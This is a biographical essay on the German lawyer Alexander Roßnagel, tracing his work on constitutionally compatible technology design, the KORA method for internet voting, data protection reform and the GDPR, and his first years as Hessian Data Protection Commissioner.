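# Alexander Roßnagel: career in technology law and data protection

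## Legal training and early work on nuclear power and computing, to the early 1990s

Alexander Roßnagel, born in Mannheim in 1950, is a German lawyer whose career has focused on the relation between law and technology. He held a chair of public law at the University of Kassel, and since 1 March 2021 he has been the Hessian Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, an independent supervisor elected by the Landtag, Hesse's state parliament. He also co-founded ITeG, Kassel's research centre for information systems design, and served as spokesman of Forum Privatheit, a publicly funded research network on privacy.

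All of this work shares the idea that, in a society shaped by technology, legal aims such as freedom, democracy and legal certainty are achieved only if people also build them into technical systems, in rough paraphrase of the University of Kassel's profile page, *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*. He named the same aim for his term as Commissioner, according to Forum Privatheit's *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020). His early books, however, are about nuclear power stations rather than data protection.

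### The path to a German chair of law

German law professors qualify for both legal practice and university teaching. Law students take a first state examination after their studies and a second after practical training, the Referendariat. The second examination qualifies them to become judges or lawyers. Those who want a chair also complete a doctorate and then the Habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that usually rests on a second, larger thesis. The Habilitation confers the *venia legendi*, the right to teach particular subjects, and universities normally offer a chair only after that.

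All this takes a long time. Universität Heidelberg's *CV Prof. Mußgnug* shows that one Heidelberg public lawyer passed his first examination in 1957 and his second in 1962, took his doctorate in 1963 and his Habilitation in 1969, and got his first chair in 1971. The order can vary a little. Wolfgang Kahl took his doctorate in the middle of his practical training, with a year's special leave to finish the dissertation, according to Universität Heidelberg's *Wolfgang Kahl Lebenslauf* (2015).

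Roßnagel completed his Habilitation at Heidelberg in 1992. Nomos in Baden-Baden published the 330-page thesis the next year as *Rechtswissenschaftliche Technikfolgenforschung* (Roßnagel, 1993), which means roughly "research by legal scholars into the consequences of technology". The subtitle describes the book as the outlines of a research discipline. He was past forty by then and had already written or co-written at least four books on technology and fundamental rights, so the thesis gave a name to work he had long been doing.

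### Nuclear power and the Kalkar decision

IxTheo's library record *Roßnagel, Alexander 1950-* lists *Grundrechte und Kernkraftwerke* ("Fundamental Rights and Nuclear Power Stations") among his books. The book's annex reprints the Federal Constitutional Court's decision of 8 August 1978 on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. A fast breeder produces more fissile material than it consumes, in the form of plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. A neighbour had challenged the reactor's construction permit in court. The administrative court that heard the appeal doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act could authorise a reactor with such consequences, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

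The Constitutional Court upheld the act. It held that parliament must itself take the basic decision for or against nuclear power, because that decision affects citizens so deeply, and that parliament had done so. The act could leave the details open by requiring precautions according to the "state of science and technology", since safety standards would then rise with knowledge. The state must protect its citizens' life and health, but demanding absolute safety would rule out nearly every technology. People therefore have to bear the residual risk that remains once damage has been ruled out by the standard of practical reason. Only the future could show whether the breeder would do more good than harm. The Court left that forecast to parliament and government, which would have to reconsider it if the facts changed.

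This reasoning deals mostly with the reactor as a physical hazard, which most directly affects the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Roßnagel's next books dealt with the liberties of people who might never come near any radiation. They were Roßnagel (1983), *Bedroht die Kernenergie unsere Freiheit?* ("Does Nuclear Energy Threaten Our Freedom?"), whose subtitle refers to the future security system of nuclear installations, and Roßnagel (1984), *Radioaktiver Zerfall der Grundrechte?* ("Radioactive Decay of Fundamental Rights?"). The philosopher Klaus Michael Meyer-Abich, who had published on the "social compatibility" of energy systems in 1981, contributed to both, and Roßnagel's own term, constitutional compatibility, seems to derive from that phrase.

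Roßnagel gave his most compact account of how protecting a technical system comes to restrict freedom in a lecture to the German sociologists' congress of 1986, printed as Roßnagel (1987), *Die Untersuchung der Verfassungsverträglichkeit von Techniksystemen*. His example is computing, but the argument also applies to nuclear reactors. People can disturb a technical system through carelessness or abuse it on purpose, so its operator needs safeguards aimed at people, and these cannot work without affecting those people's liberties. At a nuclear plant, such safeguards might include background checks on staff or surveillance of anyone suspected of planning sabotage or the theft of plutonium. The more damage a failure could do, the harder it is for those responsible to do without the safeguards. Roßnagel thought that in some cases the conflict between freedom and security could then be resolved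 only by sacrificing one of them.

This argument does not depend on a reactor failing, since very thorough policing may be the reason a plant never leaks. German opponents of nuclear power called a country that relied on such policing an *Atomstaat*, or nuclear state, a term the journalist Robert Jungk popularized in 1977. Roßnagel used it in the title of his 1986 article for the journal *Vorgänge*, *Kein Staat mit dem Atomstaat?*, which is a pun on a German idiom for something that is nothing to be proud of.

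### Compatible with the constitution, or merely constitutional

In the Kalkar case, the Court had compared a statute with the constitution in force. Roßnagel explained in his 1986 lecture why such a comparison was not enough for his purpose, though he did not mention Kalkar.

Roßnagel defines constitutional compatibility as the compatibility of the social preconditions and consequences of technical change with the goals of the Basic Law, by which he means its ideas of freedom, equality, democracy and limits on power. A technology can be lawful and still be poorly compatible with these goals. He insists that the concept is neither the same as constitutionality nor the opposite of unconstitutionality.

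His reason is that the interpretation of the constitution changes. The constitution has to be somewhat flexible, or the legal system could not develop. Because the Basic Law covers so much of social life, a large social change can prevail only if lawyers and courts come to read the constitution differently. What is unlawful today may therefore be lawful tomorrow, and anyone who then checks the new practice against the new reading will see no loss, because the standard has weakened along with what it measures. For example, Roßnagel says that people who have grown used to more and more information processing will also have a different concept of freedom.

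Roßnagel addressed this by keeping the standard of evaluation fixed. The examiner first estimates how a technical system will develop under expected social conditions, what pressure it will put on the constitution or what openings it will create, and how the legal system is likely to react. The examiner then compares the expected legal changes with today's standard of liberty, democratic participation and control of power. The result is a matter of degree, and the more room a development gives to fundamental rights, the more compatible it is. The test can therefore help in choosing between designs, which a simple verdict of lawful or unlawful cannot do.

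In 1978 the Court left the forecast to the politicians. Roßnagel differed mainly in wanting legal scholars to make forecasts too, and to include the future of legal concepts in them.

One worry about this is that everything depends on the forecast, and long-range forecasts about technology and society are often poor. Another is that it seems arbitrary to make the liberties of 1986 the standard for the citizens of 2026 if constitutions must be free to evolve. The lecture does not fully answer the second worry, but the most famous German judgment on data protection suggests an answer.

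### The census judgment of 1983

In 1982 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, unanimously passed a law for a national census. The law required residents to fill in an eight-page questionnaire, and the authorities meant to use the answers for administration as well as statistics, for example to correct the population registers. Protests, lawsuits and constitutional complaints followed. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the law. In a lecture in Kiel forty years later, which he described as the views of a contemporary witness, Roßnagel reviewed what the judgment had established (Roßnagel 2023, *Meilensteine durch Datenschutz-Entscheidungen*).

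Before the census judgment, the Court had protected personality by distinguishing intimate, private and public spheres. The judgment started instead from what automated processing can do with data. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell with reasonable certainty what others know about them may no longer feel free to plan and decide for themselves. They therefore derived a right to informational self-determination from human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, each person may, as a rule, decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. Processing without consent interferes with the right and needs a specific basis in statute.

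The right has limits. The Court held that people do not own their data as they own physical objects, because information about a person is also a picture of social reality. The legislature can restrict the right for pressing public interests, but only under conditions that have shaped data protection law ever since. Roßnagel lists clear and specific legal rules, proportionality, a fixed purpose for the data, a ban on stockpiling it, a separation of powers in handling information, rights to information, access and deletion, and the involvement of independent data protection commissioners. The judges also justified the right as a protection for democracy, which depends on citizens who are able to act and take part. People who never know who knows what about them may stop doing so.

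By Roßnagel's count, the Constitutional Court has since relied on the judgment in more than 200 decisions, and eleven German states have written the right into their constitutions. He most values the judgment's method, by which, he argues, fundamental rights can develop to meet new risks while the level of protection stays the same. This partly answers the worry about a fixed standard, because the wording and reach of a right may change as much as technology requires, so long as people end up no less free. It does not explain why a later generation should not be allowed to choose a different balance, and perhaps no legal method could.

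### From reactors to computers

In July 1986 a project group called Constitutionally Compatible Technology Design, later known as provet, began to apply the test to information and communications technology. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for the work through a programme on socially compatible technology. *Digitalisierung der Grundrechte?* ("Digitising Fundamental Rights?"), by Roßnagel and co-authors, appeared in the programme's book series in 1990. According to its subtitle, it is a study of the constitutional compatibility of information and communications technology. The German national library lists it as volume 8, with 336 pages.

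The 1986 lecture shows how the group meant to proceed. Roßnagel sorted the parts of the field by how predictable they were. He began with the need for security, where he repeated his argument about nuclear power almost unchanged. Once a society depends on computer networks to function, he reasoned, it can no longer tolerate their failure, and the pressure to monitor the people who use and run them grows.

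He listed shifts of power next. Computing suits the needs of large organisations better than those of individuals, so he expected it to widen the gap in power between police and citizens, public offices and their clients, corporations and their customers or suppliers, and employers and works councils. He also thought that cheap ways of making behaviour visible might change how people judge privacy, and that they could come to see the relative anonymity of city life as a past liberal episode.

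The effects on everyday life were the hardest to predict. Roßnagel's example was the telephone. A fully digital network would turn all communication beyond shouting distance into data, which the state or companies could then analyse. Just knowing this might make people more careful about what they say. His argument is very close to the census judgment, in which the court was also concerned about what people give up when they cannot tell who is watching.

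Roßnagel also thought that the same technology might make direct democracy easier to organise, provide the coordination that a complex society needs for real decentralisation, and improve public administration's work in protecting and helping people.

### Objections, and how the forecasts fared

Roßnagel argued in the lecture's opening paragraphs that this method helps people find, among many possible technical developments, the one that best fits the constitution. He anticipated the criticism that it was a lawyer's way of opposing technology and rejected it, saying that technology itself benefits from finding the best fit.

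Defenders of nuclear power argued on different grounds. Wagner (1989), at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, opposed a court application that called the use of plutonium unconstitutional in *Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung?*. An appendix compares the toxicity of plutonium with that of other poisons, including botulinum toxin. This comparison concerns life and health and does not address Roßnagel's point about guards and background checks.

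His opponents have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether the Basic Law forbids nuclear power. Raetzke (2022), in *Entwürfe eines Neunzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, told the Bundestag that longer running times for the last three German reactors would violate no fundamental right and that the legislature was free to decide, which is close to what the Court had held in 1978. Roßnagel's own later work fits with this. Roßnagel (2016), in *Verankerung des Atomausstiegs im Grundgesetz*, examined five ways of writing the nuclear phase-out into the Basic Law for a federal commission on nuclear waste, including a new sentence beside the right to life. Such an amendment would be unnecessary if the constitution already prohibited reactors.

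Roßnagel's forecasts about computing have a mixed record. Governments did want the data from the digital telephone network, as he had expected, and passed laws that made providers store it. But the courts resisted more than he had feared. His list of milestones includes six judgments of the European Court of Justice against such data retention between 2014 and 2022. It also includes a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, which the German Constitutional Court created after North Rhine-Westphalia had allowed its domestic intelligence service to search computers secretly online. In both cases, however, judges acted years after the technology had arrived, while testing a design for compatibility was meant to address such problems beforehand.

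## The Kassel chair, university leadership and research groups, 1993 to 2021

Lawyers can test a design for compatibility beforehand only if they work alongside the people who build the system. Roßnagel was able to arrange this at the University of Kassel. His professorship covered public law, technology law and environmental protection law, according to a 2020 Forum Privatheit press release. He probably took it up in 1993, the year after his Habilitation, and certainly held it by 1998, when his project group, provet, became part of the chair.

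Roßnagel gave his farewell lecture, "Technology, Law and Power", on 27 May 2019, according to the University of Kassel's *Farewell Lecture by Prof. Dr. Alexander Roßnagel*. The university had made him a senior professor that March, and he remained one until July 2022, more than a year into his term as Commissioner.

Gerrit Hornung, who spoke in Roßnagel's honour at the farewell, had by then taken over much of his field. Hornung was a member of provet from 2002 to 2004 and wrote his doctoral thesis on the legal problems of smartcards, including the new German identity card. He was provet's managing director from 2006 to 2011 and then held a chair in Passau. In 2015 he returned to Kassel as professor of public law, IT law and environmental law, according to the University of Kassel's *Prof. Dr. Gerrit Hornung, LL.M*. The handover therefore took several years, and from May 2018 he and Roßnagel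 ran provet together.

### provet, ITeG and Forum Privatheit

provet is older than Roßnagel's chair. It was at first a registered association in Darmstadt, and a group at Kassel has continued its research since 1998, as the University of Kassel's *Projektgruppe verfassungsverträgliche Technikgestaltung* explains. The association did not disappear. provet (2014) invited its members to Kassel that October for talks on how much data protection and information security future research would need.

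The group worked out technical designs, including ones for digital telephone systems, signature algorithms, electronic payment and internet shops. It also recommended legislation on electronic signatures, data protection in online services and data protection audits. It started early partly because it is much cheaper to take account of the law while developing a system than to rebuild the system later. Ministries, foundations, companies and the German Research Foundation (DFG) paid for the projects. The DFG's *Professor Dr. Alexander Roßnagel* lists one on informational self-determination in Web 2.0 and another on an electronic laboratory notebook whose entries would hold up as evidence.

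In 2005 Roßnagel founded ITeG with two Kassel colleagues, Klaus David and Udo Winand. They wanted researchers from different disciplines to work together so that IT systems would win acceptance and avoid harmful effects. provet became a department of ITeG, which the university made a research centre in 2014. The University of Kassel lists Roßnagel as deputy managing director from April 2015 to 2021, while the 2020 press release calls him ITeG's director. ITeG evidently has several directors, since Hornung's university profile describes Hornung as "one of the directors", and Roßnagel was probably one of them as well as deputy managing director.

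In 2020 Forum Privatheit consisted of seven institutions, including ITeG and Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research coordinated the network, and the federal research ministry funded it. Its job was to encourage public debate about privacy, and it published short policy papers for this purpose. One of them, *Die neue Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (Roßnagel and Nebel, 2016), considered whether the new European law could meet present challenges. Roßnagel remained the network's spokesman after his election as Commissioner. According to Forum Privatheit, he argued that supervisory authorities need researchers to get data protection into products early, and that researchers benefit from seeing the authorities' everyday problems.

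### From the constitution to a computer system

provet's best-known product is a method, KORA. The letters stand for *Konkretisierung rechtlicher Anforderungen*, or making legal requirements concrete. Neumann and Volkamer, in *A Holistic Framework for the Evaluation of Internet Voting Systems*, credit it to a 1993 work by Hammer, Pordesch and Roßnagel, which dealt with the lawful design of company telephone systems.

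Elections illustrate the problem KORA addresses. Article 38 of the Basic Law requires that members of the Bundestag be elected by secret ballot, but it does not specify which data a server may store or for how long, which a programmer needs to know. KORA works from the law to a technical design in four steps, from legal requirements to legal criteria, then to technical goals and finally to design proposals.

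On 3 March 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the voting machines then in use, and the ordinance governing them, were unconstitutional, but it did not rule out electronic voting in principle. According to the DFG's *Constitutional Compliant Electronic Voting*, Roßnagel and the computer scientists Johannes Buchmann and Melanie Volkamer ran a project from 2010 to 2014 to find out what a constitutional system would look like, build one and propose a new ordinance. *Holistic and Law Compatible IT Security Evaluation* (Simić-Draws, Neumann and colleagues, 2013), which Roßnagel co-wrote, applies the legal half of the method to the secrecy of the ballot.

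The lawyers first ask what a rule does for society and how the technology might help or endanger that function. For ballot secrecy, they arrive at a requirement called "indeterminable choice", which means that nobody but the voter may be able to connect a voter with a vote. Voters may tell anyone how they voted, but they must not be able to prove it, because a vote that cannot be proved is hard to buy or extort. Even anonymous votes must stay secret until the polls close, since otherwise late voters would have tactical information that early voters lacked.

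**Legal criteria.** The next step makes the requirement more specific without yet choosing a technical solution. Indeterminable choice yields three criteria:

- Unknown content means that no one except the voter can learn what a ballot says before voting ends.
- Unknown voter means that no one can link a ballot to a person, at the latest from the moment when officials start counting.
- Data minimisation means that the system collects no more personal data than the election needs, which leaves less material for making such a link.

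In a polling station, the ballot box largely protects the secrecy of the vote. Once a ballot is mixed with the others, nobody can tell whose it is, and nobody opens the box until voting ends. A server lacks this natural protection because it is difficult to delete data completely or to break the link between a voter and an electronic ballot.

The technical goals step moves from legal language to engineering language. Simić-Draws and colleagues leave this step to others, but Neumann and Volkamer used KORA to derive sixteen technical requirements for internet voting, two of which closely match the criteria. "Fairness" requires that the system give no evidence of any voter's intention before the election ends. "Secrecy" requires that the system reveal no more about a voter's intention than the election result does. This wording is more exact than the constitution's because it allows for what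 the result itself reveals. If everyone in a village votes for the same party, the published result shows how each of them voted, and no software can prevent that.

The last step, design proposals, names features that a developer can build. Simić-Draws and colleagues do not formally carry out this step, but some of their security objectives are specific enough to show what it would produce. They want at least three separate components (the program on the voter's device, a registration server and a ballot-box server), which hold different kinds of data so that nobody can link a name to a vote. The connection between them must hide the vote from eavesdroppers, and the length of the message must not reveal how many candidates the voter marked. For registration, they suggest using a pseudonym from an electronic identity card and the voter's region instead of name, date of birth and address.

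### How much secrecy is enough?

In the SecVote workshop slides *Deducing technical requirements from legal regulations* (2012), Volkamer describes KORA as an iterative process with "no automation". Neumann and Volkamer likewise write that when a new idea arises at the technical stage, the lawyers may need to return to the first or second step to check whether the law supports it.

The hardest judgement is how secure a system has to be, because absolute secrecy is impossible and statutes rarely set a threshold. Simić-Draws and colleagues take their answer from the law on industrial plants, citing Roßnagel's work on safety proofs in nuclear law. They prefer to have experts list the threats that the system must withstand rather than calculate the probability of harm, because a lawyer can't use a probability until someone decides which probabilities are tolerable. Threats that are not on the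 list, and the chance that a safeguard fails, count as remaining risk, which is roughly the residual risk of the Kalkar decision applied to elections.

Engineers need not draw up the list alone. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, an evaluator may deal with some threats by assuming that they will not arise. Simić-Draws and colleagues have lawyers review these assumptions. They reject, for example, the assumption that nobody can read votes on their way to the server, because an attacker could do so through a wireless router and ballot secrecy is too important to depend on an assumption. The system itself must then protect the votes. But they accept the assumption that an election official can see only part of the stored data, since an established German security standard already contains measures for restricting access.

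This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends heavily on the experts' knowledge of past failures. Engineers can learn from a long record of accidents in industrial plants, but only a much shorter one in internet elections. According to Volkamer's slides, no traditional voting system and no proposed electronic one meets the security goals without assumptions, and it is hard to discuss with lawyers which assumptions are acceptable, because an "assumption" is not generally a legal concept.

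Simić-Draws and colleagues argue that no one should be able to link votes to voters for at least as long as the voters live, since someone who learned of an old vote could use it to pressure the voter in a later election. If an electronic system relies on encryption for this, the encryption would have to stay secure for perhaps seventy years. Volkamer asks in the slides whether better public checking of the count could justify assuming that cryptography will still work in the future, but leaves the question open.

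Her question also shows that constitutional principles can conflict. The 2009 judgment required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Cutting the link between voter and ballot early helps protect secrecy, but it may prevent voters from checking afterwards that the system counted their ballots correctly. The legislature has some freedom to limit one principle for the sake of another. Neumann, Kahlert and colleagues (2013) point out in *Modeling the German Legal Latitude Principles* that the Constitutional Court has repeatedly accepted postal voting, which Germany introduced in 1956, but did not accept the voting machines. KORA can reveal such a conflict but has no rule for resolving it, although Volkamer's slides exclude lower cost and faster results as justifications in themselves.

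The starting point affects the outcome. Neumann and Volkamer started only from the election principles and left out informational self-determination, which they considered too specific to one legal system. Simić-Draws and colleagues also used data protection law, and so made data minimisation a separate criterion.

A more formal method might leave less to judgement. The American researchers Travis Breaux and Annie Antón had translated health privacy rules into formal statements of rights, obligations and constraints that software engineers could use. Simić-Draws and colleagues object that this work goes only from the law to the software, whereas lawyers and engineers need to go back and forth when goals conflict. They concede that their own approach depends on expert interpretation, and they suggest studying how far it could be formalised. The objection seems right for constitutional principles,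 which are much vaguer than the rules for American health insurers. Because of that vagueness, two competent teams could start from the same article of the Basic Law and end up with different systems. KORA's main advantage would then be that they could find the step at which they diverged.

### The 2001 report

KORA helps only those who already want to build a lawful system, so Roßnagel needed legislation to reach everyone else. Germany was late in adapting its data protection law to a 1995 European directive, and the federal government planned a quick adaptation first and a thorough reform later. The country's data protection commissioners accepted this plan on the understanding that there was a firm political will to carry out the later reform, as the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten's *Modernisierung des Datenschutzrechts jetzt* shows.

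Roßnagel wrote the expert report for that second stage with Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist in Dresden, and Hansjürgen Garstka, Berlin's data protection commissioner. They finished it in September 2001 and handed it to the Interior Ministry on 12 November. By then, after the attacks of 11 September, politicians had begun to blame data protection for helping terrorists. In *Datenschutz im Internet*, Roßnagel and Pfitzmann called the accusation unjustified, because German law had already allowed extensive surveillance of telecommunications before the attacks.

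The Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht des Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2002) reprints a detailed summary of the proposals, though the summary comes from Garstka's own office and is naturally favourable. The proposals were for one general act to replace rules scattered over hundreds of statutes, with exceptions only for fields that need them, such as security. The act would also have covered telecommunications and online services, keeping the high level of protection they already had.

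They were willing to loosen the law in places. They thought the ban on processing without consent or a statutory basis no longer suited an information society, and proposed a general permission for processing that obviously harms nobody. They also proposed lighter rules for data that machines handle only to provide a technical service, such as passing on a message, if the operator kept the data to a minimum, used them for nothing else and deleted them at once.

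In return, they wanted products and processes designed to permit only operations that fit the purpose for which the data were collected. The state should set requirements for products, let manufacturers have their products certified and give preference to privacy-friendly technology in its own offices. Companies could submit to voluntary audits. Supervisory authorities should be able to order private firms to delete unlawfully processed data, and associations and competitors should be able to sue.

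Few of the report's proposals became law at the time. The federal act of May 2001 already required data avoidance and the offer of anonymous or pseudonymous use, and it contained a first provision on audits, but it predated the report and did not draw on it. The federal government called the report an important contribution and declined to assess its proposals one by one, although it rejected lawsuits by associations as inexpedient. In his 2011 Berlin lecture, *Modernes Datenschutzrecht in Europa*, Roßnagel complained that everything had only got worse in the previous ten years. The central provision on data processing by private bodies had grown to 11 paragraphs and 1,429 words, although the law was supposed to give citizens rights they could understand.

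### The quarrel with technology neutrality

In the 2011 lecture, Roßnagel also gave his fullest account of why he thought tidying up the law would not be enough. He argued that the basic rules of data protection came from the 1960s and 1970s, when computing centres processed data that people had entered on forms. The internet then created a social space in which every action leaves traces, but people could still stay out of it by disconnecting. They lose that option once computers are embedded in cars, homes and everyday objects.

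He thought the old principles would then fail for practical reasons. Nobody would read a thousand notices a day about what the surrounding devices were recording. A system that learned its user's habits would have to build profiles, whatever the original purpose of the data. And if people used their devices as a memory aid, storing only what was necessary would make no sense, because nobody knows in advance what they will want to remember.

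Some of his remedies were technical. A device could signal that it was collecting data, and the user's phone could compare the device's privacy policy with preset preferences and then consent, refuse or give a warning. He also wanted manufacturers to check their products, document the checks and deliver the products with privacy-friendly default settings, because the companies that process data are often stuck with whatever the manufacturer has built. He argued for technical protection on the grounds that people can break a rule of conduct but not a technical limit. This is too strong as a general claim, since attackers often get around technical limits, and his own group's voting research lists many ways of doing so.

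The GDPR met some of these demands. In *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht*, a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Roßnagel and Geminn (2019) found that the regulation had improved the position of consumers in many respects. They name the right to take one's data to another provider, the right to complain, the sanctions and the duty to protect data through system design. However, that duty falls on those who process data, not on the manufacturers Roßnagel had wanted to reach.

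His main criticism concerns technology neutrality, the principle that the law should protect people in the same way whatever technology processes their data. Roßnagel accepts that a law should not be written for one product, but objects that the GDPR's drafters left out rules for particular risks altogether. FIfF (2018), an association of computer professionals, summarised his view as being that the regulation contains no specific answers on social networks, cloud computing, big data or "intelligent" video surveillance. According to a 2016 paper for a Bundestag committee, which cites his earlier work on the subject, the regulation even made some of these uses easier by dropping the explicit opt-in for consent and loosening the rule that data must serve a fixed purpose.

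There is a good case for technology-neutral rules, because European data protection law changes only about once in twenty years, by Roßnagel's reckoning, and a detailed rule on the radio chips of 2011 would look outdated by now. He had also spent years criticising German legislators for passing a new special rule after every scandal, so his call for more specific rules may seem inconsistent. His solution is to regulate functions. ITeG slides from the University of Kassel (2016) call this "limited technology neutrality", under which legislators identify the technical functions that matter for people's rights and set requirements for them. A rule on recognising faces in public, for example, could apply to any camera or software that does so. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but legislators must still foresee which functions will be dangerous, a forecasting problem that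 Roßnagel had faced since the 1980s.

His position on European uniformity is less clear. In 2011 he warned against full harmonisation because it would stop countries from modernising their law until the next European reform. Later, in the Humanistische Union's *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, he faulted the GDPR for failing to create uniform law. According to FIfF, the regulation contains some 70 clauses that leave matters to national legislators. The two criticisms are compatible if he was judging the GDPR by its own aims in the second, but a defender of the regulation could fairly reply that those clauses provide some of the national freedom he had asked for.

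He was more hopeful about enforcement. He thought the regulation's greatest gain was its tougher sanctions and the partly stronger powers of the supervisory authorities.

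## Election as Commissioner and the first years in office, 2020 to 2024

Roßnagel became head of the Hessian authority in March 2021 and now held those powers himself. The office is the oldest of its kind, and its first holder had already made one of Roßnagel's main arguments.

### The office

In the 1960s Hesse set up a central computing office for the state administration and supported regional computing centres for its municipalities. People worried that computers would threaten citizens' privacy and let the government know far more than the Landtag, the parliament that was supposed to control it. The Landtag responded with the Data Protection Act of 7 October 1970, the first in the world, as Roßnagel recounts in his introduction to HBDI's *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (HDSIG)* (2023). (HBDI is the German abbreviation for both the Commissioner and his authority.)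 The act had only 17 sections and applied only to machine processing in Hesse's public administration.

The first Commissioner, Willi Birkelbach, took office in June 1971. He worked from the State Chancellery, but the government could not give him instructions. His staff was a technical official, a senior civil servant and a typist. Besides enforcing the act, he had to watch whether computers were shifting power from parliament to the executive. That duty is still in Hessian law, and Roßnagel knows of no other data protection act with the same provision. In his 1986 lecture, he had tried to forecast very similar shifts of power.

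Roßnagel's first report, HBDI's *50. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz*, covers 2021. In the foreword, he quotes a warning from Birkelbach's first annual report. Birkelbach wrote in March 1972 that once an administration has paid for its computers and reorganised its work around them, the law will adapt to the machines, and adding safeguards afterwards will be expensive or impossible. provet later gave much the same reason for bringing lawyers in early.

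The office gained most of its present strength after 2010, when the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had not made its supervisory authorities independent enough. A Hessian act of 2011 raised the Commissioner's authority to the rank of a ministry and made it responsible for supervising private companies as well as public bodies. Under the GDPR, the Commissioner can advise, investigate, order data to be corrected or deleted, and restrict or ban processing. He can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. He cannot fine a public authority, so with a ministry he has to rely on persuasion and, if that fails, on orders.

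The state government proposes a candidate, and the Landtag elects the Commissioner for five years by a simple majority of the members present. By custom, the Landtag holds no debate before the vote, to avoid damaging the Commissioner's standing. As a result, nobody tests the candidate's programme in public. After the election, only the courts can review the Commissioner's decisions. To remove a Commissioner, at least 15 members must sign a motion, two thirds of the Landtag must support it, and the state's constitutional court must then find grounds for dismissal. The Landtag can also summon the Commissioner to explain his work, which Roßnagel considers legally problematic but politically important.

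In 2018 the Landtag added freedom of information to the office's tasks. Anyone may now ask a Hessian public body for official information without giving a reason, and may turn to the Commissioner if the body refuses. HBDI presents this as the counterpart of data protection, because it extends what citizens know about the administration, while data protection limits what the administration knows about them. But the right applies to municipalities and counties only if they have adopted it in a bylaw, and by 2023 only a minority had done so. As a result, people often cannot use it with their own town hall, the authority they deal with most. The Commissioner received 123 complaints and requests for advice about freedom of information in 2021, far fewer than his data protection cases.

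### The election and his aims

The Landtag elected Roßnagel on 10 December 2020. He succeeded Michael Ronellenfitsch, who had led the authority for 17 years (MLex, *Roßnagel named new head of Hesse data watchdog*, 2020). He took office on 1 March 2021 for an initial five years.

On the day of his election, Roßnagel said that companies and public offices know more and more about citizens, while citizens find it harder to see what happens to their data, let alone defend themselves. He said an independent authority should protect them and restore some of the balance of power. He also promised to make data processing more transparent and to inform people about risks and rights, but he preferred privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start. Forum Privatheit reported his reasoning that if a system makes an intrusion on fundamental rights technically impossible,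 nobody has to forbid, pursue or punish it.

This argument concerns the limits of enforcement as well as rights. A ban works only if someone notices a breach and the authority has time to investigate it and, increasingly, to defend its decision in court. In 2023 Roßnagel had about 60 full-time posts for all his office's work, including the 22 tasks that the GDPR alone assigns to him. His slides for an April 2022 talk, *Aktuelle Themen der Datenschutzaufsicht* (Roßnagel, 2022), list 5,179 complaints, 2,123 consultations and 2,016 reports of data breaches, compared with 32 orders and 29 fines. An office with this workload has good reason to focus on preventing breaches.

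As Commissioner, Roßnagel did not build the systems, and the GDPR's duty of data protection by design does not bind the manufacturers who do. He could therefore influence manufacturers only through their customers. His first large case showed how awkward this is when the customers are schools.

### Video conferencing after Schrems II

On 16 July 2020 the European Court of Justice decided Schrems II, a case named after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The Court annulled a European Commission decision that had allowed companies to send personal data to certified recipients in the United States. It did so because American intelligence services could monitor the data disproportionately and people outside the United States had no effective legal remedy. Anyone who still wanted to send data there needed additional safeguards against access by the American authorities.

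Roßnagel praised the Court for making clear that the GDPR's level of protection must not drop when data leave Europe. In HBDI he also complained that the judges had not explained which safeguards would be enough, or how a public body that depended heavily on American suppliers could put them in place.

By then many schools were teaching through American video services. A video lesson produces names, network addresses, records of who spoke to whom, and pictures and sound from children's homes. In April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, the Hessian authority had announced it would tolerate almost all such systems. In July 2020, shortly before or after the judgment, it extended this policy to 31 July 2021. The authority made both decisions under Ronellenfitsch, so Roßnagel inherited the deadline and had to decide whether to keep it.

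Roßnagel at first kept the deadline of 31 July 2021 for ending the toleration of Microsoft Teams in Hessian schools. In a statement of 14 June 2021, which the blog post *Toleration of MS Teams in Hessian schools ends on July 31, 2021* describes, he argued that the ministry of education had promised every school a single lawful and technically capable state video system by the deadline. Schools would then, he said, no longer have a factual reason to use anything else.

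A head teacher could object that the promised system was not yet working, and that a school which had spent a year training its staff on Microsoft Teams would have to start again. Roßnagel accepted part of this. He said the early pandemic decisions were understandable in the circumstances, though their result was contrary to data protection law, and he wanted to correct them "little by little". The authority's website also lists a notice adjusting the switch-over period for schools, so the July date did not hold for everyone. This was probably unavoidable. If the case for ending the toleration was that a lawful alternative existed, it depended on the ministry delivering that alternative on time.

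Birkelbach's warning fits this case closely. The schools had bought first and asked about safeguards later, understandably, because their buildings were closed. Within a year, this habit was constraining the law.

Universities were a different problem. Many lecturers had settled on Zoom and the state was not going to supply a replacement, so Roßnagel looked for a way to change the system. HBDI published guidance on using Zoom for university courses in compliance with data protection law. In 2022, HBDI and the University of Kassel worked out the solution that became known as the Hessian model. Under this model, an EU-based processor independent of Zoom runs the service. End-to-end encryption protects the content of the sessions so the operator cannot read it, and further measures keep students' data from reaching the United States. The university uses Zoom only for teaching and offers another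 system for confidential conversations.

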